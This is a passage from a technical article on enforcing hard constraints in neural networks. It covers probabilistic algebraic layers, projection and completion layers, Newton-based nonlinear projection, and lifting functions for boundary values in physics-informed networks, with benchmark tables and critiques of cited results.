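Kurscheidt and colleagues keep the SPL's formula, q × c / Z, but change both factors. In their probabilistic algebraic layer (PAL), c tests whether the outputs satisfy a constraint built from linear inequalities joined with "and", "or" and "not", and q is a polynomial in the outputs. The network predicts the polynomial's coefficients from the input. Polynomials can approximate any density closely and can be integrated exactly over regions with straight edges. The layer uses a weighted sum of squared polynomials to keep the density from going negative.

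Most of the work happens once, before training.

1. A solver splits the allowed region into convex pieces that don't overlap. It makes each case exclude the ones before it, like "cat", "dog but no cat" and "neither". In the example, the first piece is everything below the triangle, with an area of 1. The second is what remains to the left and above (1.3125), and the third is what remains on the right (1.1875).
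2. The program cuts each piece into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. Seven triangles cover the three pieces.
3. For each term of the polynomial, such as y2², it computes the integral over every simplex. It evaluates the term at a fixed set of points and adds the results with fixed weights, a method that is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree.
4. It adds up the results and stores one number per term.

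The stored integrals of the terms 1 and y2² over the region are 3.5 and 1.292. If the network predicts the density 1 + 3·y2² for one input, then Z = 3.5 + 3 × 1.292 ≈ 7.375. If it predicts 2 + 0.5·y2² for another, then Z = 2 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.292 ≈ 7.646. Neither calculation requires a new integral, however complicated the region is.

Training uses the same loss as the SPL, −ln q + ln Z, and the gradients are exact. The main alternative, rejection sampling, estimates Z by drawing random points and counting how many land in the allowed region, and must repeat this for every input. In one test with a polynomial of degree 12 and 10,000 inputs, PAL's integrator took less than 10 seconds, while sampling took up to an hour. Step 1 also affects speed, because a rule that joins N inequalities with "or" can produce 2^N − 1 pieces if every true/false combination is listed, but only N if each piece excludes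 the earlier cases.

After training, the layer can also compute probabilities for new constraints. If an obstacle appears on the map, the program integrates the same density over the part of the allowed region outside the obstacle and divides by Z. The result is the exact probability, under the model, that a predicted position avoids the obstacle.

### Predicting where people walk

Kurscheidt and colleagues tested PAL on the Stanford drone dataset, which contains aerial videos of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus. In two scenes, they traced the areas where nobody can go, such as buildings, and turned them into linear inequalities. Integrating the most complicated polynomial on one of these maps took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor.

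In the main test, a network receives five points from a trajectory and predicts a density for the other positions on it. The table compares PAL with a network that predicts a mixture of Gaussians, or bell-shaped densities, and with DeepSeaProbLog, a version of DeepProbLog for continuous quantities. PAL uses splines, which are polynomials joined end to end at points called knots. DeepSeaProbLog rewards the network during training for keeping its probability inside the allowed area. The score is the average logarithm of the density at the true positions, so higher is better. The other columns give the share of probability in forbidden areas.

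| Model | Score, scene 1 | Forbidden, scene 1 | Score, scene 2 | Forbidden, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, 10 knots | −2.08 | 0% | −2.23 | 0% |
| PAL, 14 knots | −2.27 | 0% | −2.09 | 0% |
| 50 Gaussians | −2.64 | 21% | −2.39 | 15% |
| 100 Gaussians | −2.83 | 20% | −2.42 | 14% |
| DeepSeaProbLog | −3.87 | 49% | −3.61 | 36% |

For some trajectories, the Gaussian mixture put up to 70% of its probability in forbidden areas. The DeepSeaProbLog figures are for its learned density before the program discards forbidden samples, so its final samples avoid those areas.

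Part of PAL's better score comes directly from the guarantee. All the true positions must have been in allowed areas, because otherwise PAL's score would be minus infinity. Cutting the forbidden areas out of the trained 50-Gaussian model and rescaling would therefore raise its score by at least 0.24 in scene 1 and 0.16 in scene 2, to about −2.40 and −2.23. That would put it level with the smaller PAL in scene 2 but still well behind in scene 1, where the rest of the gap must come from how well each model fits the paths.

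PAL's lead is smaller when there is no input and the model only learns where people go in general. In scene 1, a PAL with 410 parameters scored −2.98, while a normalising flow (a neural density model) with about ten times as many parameters scored −2.91. The flow put about 1.2% of its probability in forbidden areas. Scene 1 has only 415 moving trajectories, so its many thousands of data points contain much less information than the same number of independent points would.

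### The limits of PAL

The inequalities must be linear, so users have to approximate a round obstacle with a polygon, and each extra side adds an inequality. The region must also be bounded, or the integral of a polynomial over it can be infinite.

The number of outputs is a more serious limit. With the two outputs predicted in the drone tests, a spline with 10 knots per axis divides the map into 9 × 9 = 81 cells, but with ten outputs it would have about 3.5 billion. The number of simplices also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Kurscheidt and colleagues' integrator was faster than an established exact one on 263 of 270 benchmark problems, but those problems had only three to five real variables.

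An equation requiring two shares to sum to 1 restricts them to a line. A line has no area, so the integral over it is zero and the layer would divide by zero. A builder can avoid this by first using the equation to eliminate one of the outputs. But physical laws often consist of many equations, and engineers often need a single prediction instead of a density. Other exact methods suit these cases better.

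| Rule | Method | What it guarantees | Extra cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", few outputs | PAL | Zero probability outside the region | Small, after a one-off integration |
| An output between two fixed limits | Rescaled sigmoid | Exact | Almost none |
| Linear equations | Completion or projection | Exact up to rounding | One small matrix calculation |
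| Linear inequalities that must all hold | Closed-form correction | Exact up to rounding, if the rules are independent | One matrix calculation |
| Nonlinear equations | Iterative projection | Within a tolerance, if the solver converges | Up to dozens of linear systems |
| Known values on a boundary | Lifting function and mask | Exact | Almost none |
| A pattern that repeats in space | Sine and cosine inputs | Exact | Almost none |
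| A differential equation, or a limit on a slope | Usually a penalty | None | None |

The second row needs little explanation. If a temperature must stay between 10 and 50 degrees, the layer returns 10 + 40 × sigmoid(score).

### Linear balances

Suppose a network predicts 0.7 and 0.4 for the two shares from the earlier example, which must sum to 1. With completion, the network predicts only some of the outputs and the program computes the others from the equations, which removes the excess. Predicting the first share gives 0.7 and 0.3, while predicting the second gives 0.6 and 0.4. The whole correction falls on the computed output, so the result depends on which share the network predicts.

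Projection spreads the correction by finding the closest pair that sums to 1, which is 0.65 and 0.35. For any set of independent linear equations By = b, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, derive the formula:

corrected y = y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(By − b)

For the shares, B is the row (1, 1), so BBᵀ = 2. The excess By − b is 0.1, so each share loses 0.1/2 = 0.05. If B doesn't depend on the input, the program can compute the matrices once, and the correction becomes a fixed linear layer.

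Completion can also fail for certain inputs. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives the rule x·a + (x − 1)·b = 1 for input x. At x = 0, the rule forces b to be −1 and leaves a unconstrained, so completion cannot compute a from b. At x = 1, it forces a to be 1 and leaves b unconstrained. Completion therefore fails at one of these inputs whichever output the network predicts, while projection works at both.

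Projection onto equations alone can return impossible values. If the network predicts shares of 1.3 and 0.1, the closest pair that sums to 1 is 1.1 and −0.1, but a share can't be negative. Min and Azizan introduce a formula that handles several linear equations and inequalities at once, including rules that change with the input. It moves each quantity that breaks its limits to the nearest limit and leaves the other constrained quantities unchanged. The rules must be independent and compatible with one another, and there can't be more of them than outputs. The shares need only two rules, that the first share lies between 0 and 1 and that the sum equals 1. The prediction of 1.3 and 0.1 then becomes 1 and 0. A prediction of 0.7 and 0.4 becomes 0.7 and 0.3, because the first share already obeyed its rule. The result always obeys the rules but isn't always the closest allowed point.

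Min and Azizan also prove that if a type of network can approximate a function that obeys the rules, it can still do so with the layer added.

The layer was tested on optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, where a lower objective is better. A conventional optimiser reached −14.28 in 1,182 milliseconds on the test set. The network with the layer reached −14.10 in 6.7 milliseconds and violated no constraints. A network trained with a penalty instead of the layer reached −13.13 in 0.4 milliseconds, but it violated all 50 equations. Training took about 17 times longer with the layer.

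A second test shows the benefit of a layer that acts on every input. The networks learned a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, but the rules covered the range from −2 to 2. Over that wider range, the squared error was 0.16 with the layer, 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 with a penalty. The penalty had little influence outside the range of the training points.

### Nonlinear equations

Many physical balance equations contain the product of two outputs. If a stream carries 1 kilogram of a substance per hour, its total flow F times the substance's fraction f must equal 1. The allowed pairs lie on a curve, and there is usually no formula for the point on it nearest to the network's prediction. A program can approximate the curve by a straight line at the current guess, project onto the line, and repeat.

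| Step | F | f | F × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| After one step | 1.9725 | 0.5083 | 1.0025 |
| After two steps | 1.9722 | 0.5071 | 1.0000004 |

The violation shrinks very quickly here, but it never becomes exactly zero, so the program stops at a tolerance.

Iftakher and colleagues use a more complete version of this idea. They use Newton's method to solve the conditions that a nearest allowed point must satisfy, with up to 30 steps and a tolerance of 0.000001 in one example. Extra variables that measure the remaining slack allow the same system to include inequalities. Because the allowed set can be curved, the solver may find an allowed point that isn't the closest one. It may also fail to converge, so a builder should check the violation after the last step.

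Training has to send gradients back through the solver. Storing every solver step is simple but takes a lot of memory. Differentiating the conditions that the final solution satisfies instead requires solving only one extra linear system per example.

### A penalty sweep on distillation data

Iftakher and colleagues compared this layer with penalties on a simulated distillation column that separates two refrigerants using an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at low temperatures. The network receives two feed flows and the reflux ratio, which sets how much of the condensed vapour returns to the column. It predicts nine quantities, including the flows and compositions at the top and bottom. Six balances link these quantities to each other and to the inputs. Four are linear in the outputs, and the other two multiply flows by fractions.

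They ran the comparison once with all six rules and once with the four linear ones, using penalty weights from 0.1 to 100. The table gives the mean squared error and the average violation on validation data.

| Training | Error, six rules | Violation, six rules | Error, four rules | Violation, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.00000004 | 0.239 | 0.00019 | 0.0069 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.0024 | 0.205 | 0.00031 | 0.0090 |
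| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.034 | 0.109 | 0.00032 | 0.0039 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.00051 | 0.0059 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 0.108 | 0.0034 | 0.0023 | 0.0064 |
| Projection | 0.111 | 0.0000002 | 0.00015 | 0.00000009 |

With six rules, the table's apparent trade-off between accuracy and physics almost certainly comes from a conflict between the rules and the simulated data, so enforcing the rules exactly makes the network's predictions wrong. The plain network reproduces the simulated values almost perfectly yet violates the rules by a wide margin, so the simulated values must violate them too. The simulations satisfy the four linear rules to about one part in a billion, which means the conflict must come from the two nonlinear balances. The cause may be a mix-up of units, since the paper lists the flows in kilograms per hour but the feed's composition in mole fractions.

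When only the four linear rules are imposed, the data and rules agree, and projection has both the lowest error and the lowest violation. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 makes the error seven times larger without reducing the violation, which suggests that the penalty does badly here because the larger weight made training harder.

Checking the training data against the equations beforehand, as one would check training labels against a circuit, would have revealed the conflict in the two nonlinear balances.

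### Exact boundary values

The standard way to fix a solution's values on a boundary is to write the output as:

u = h + m × v

Here v is the network's output. The lifting function h has the required values on the boundary, and the mask m is zero on the boundary and positive inside. On the boundary the formula reduces to u = h, whatever the network returns.

For a rod of length 1 with its ends at 20 and 80 degrees, a suitable lifting function is h = 20 + 60x and a suitable mask is m = x(1 − x). Now suppose the earlier rod, whose ends stay at zero, has starting temperature sin(πx). Setting u = sin(πx) + t·x(1 − x)·v fixes the starting temperature as well as the ends, because the mask t·x(1 − x) is also zero at t = 0. The loss then contains only the residual of the heat equation, so there are no weights to balance.

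If a pattern repeats every L units, the network can take sin(2πx/L) and cos(2πx/L) as inputs instead of x, so its output repeats automatically. Conditions on a slope at the boundary, such as how fast heat leaves a wall, are harder to build in, and practitioners often enforce them with penalty terms instead.

The lifting function should contain only what the builder knows beforehand. In the Burgers' equation test in *Adaptive Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the lifting function is the exact solution at every point. The network starts with v = 0, so the prediction is already correct before training. The reported relative error of 7 × 10⁻⁸ is therefore no evidence that the method works.

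*Reliability-Aware Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses a fairer set-up. Its lifting function for Burgers' equation is the constant 1, the solution's value at both boundaries. On a version with steep gradients, the boundary error was zero but the overall error was 37%. Returning 1 everywhere would give 41%, so the network had learned almost nothing about the interior. Multiplying v by the output of a second small network, which stays between 0.1 and 1, reduced the overall error to 0.5%, and the boundary error stayed at zero.

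### Why a differential equation usually stays a penalty

Projection corrects a finite list of numbers, not a whole function. A differential equation also involves derivatives, which depend on the values at neighbouring points, so correcting the value at one point changes the residual around it.

A grid can make the problem finite. With 100 positions and 100 moments in time, the heat equation, the end temperatures and the starting temperatures become 10,000 linear equations for 10,000 unknown temperatures. Projection could enforce them all, but only one set of temperatures satisfies them, so the layer would return the same answer whatever the network predicted. It would be a conventional solver. The distillation column has only six equations for nine outputs, which leaves something for the network to learn.

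Some differential equations leave enough freedom in their solutions that a network can satisfy them by construction. In a two-dimensional incompressible flow, the horizontal velocity u and vertical velocity v must satisfy ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0. If the network predicts a single function s, and the program sets u = ∂s/∂y and v = −∂s/∂x, the two terms cancel everywhere. The equation of motion is usually still handled with a penalty term. A conserved total is also easy to enforce, because it is only one equation at each moment. If the total mass on a grid of 1,000 cells is 2 units too high, projection subtracts 0.002 from each cell.

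Hybrid methods therefore enforce constraints exactly when they have a simple formula and use penalties for the rest. The two papers by Nguyen and colleagues enforce boundary values and repeating patterns exactly, and use penalties with automatically adjusted weights for the equation, boundary slopes and starting values.

Limits on derivatives usually call for penalty terms too. Hoshisashi, Phelan and Barucca (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs*, note that rescaling can keep an output in a range but is generally impractical for limiting its slope. They studied a heated rod with the added rules that its temperature never rises over time and its temperature profile never curves upwards. An ordinary physics-informed network had an error of 0.013, while a version with exact boundary values had no boundary error but a total error of 0.144. Guo and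 colleagues found the opposite when they compared exact and penalised boundaries.

The difference probably comes from the other penalties. A temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the equation, the conditions at the ends and both extra rules, but not the starting temperature. In the version with exact boundaries, the weights on the equation and the extra rules grew throughout training while the weight on the starting temperature stayed at 1, which pushes the network towards zero. Another method in the comparison, which also tightens its constraints in stages, had a small residual but an error of 0.463, close to the 0.467 that zero everywhere would give.

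Their own method keeps every rule as a penalty and adjusts the weights automatically. It reduced the error to 0.002 and took twice as long to train as the ordinary network. On a harder problem, fluid flow past a cylinder, it did no better than the ordinary network on the velocities, and two of the stricter methods did better than both.
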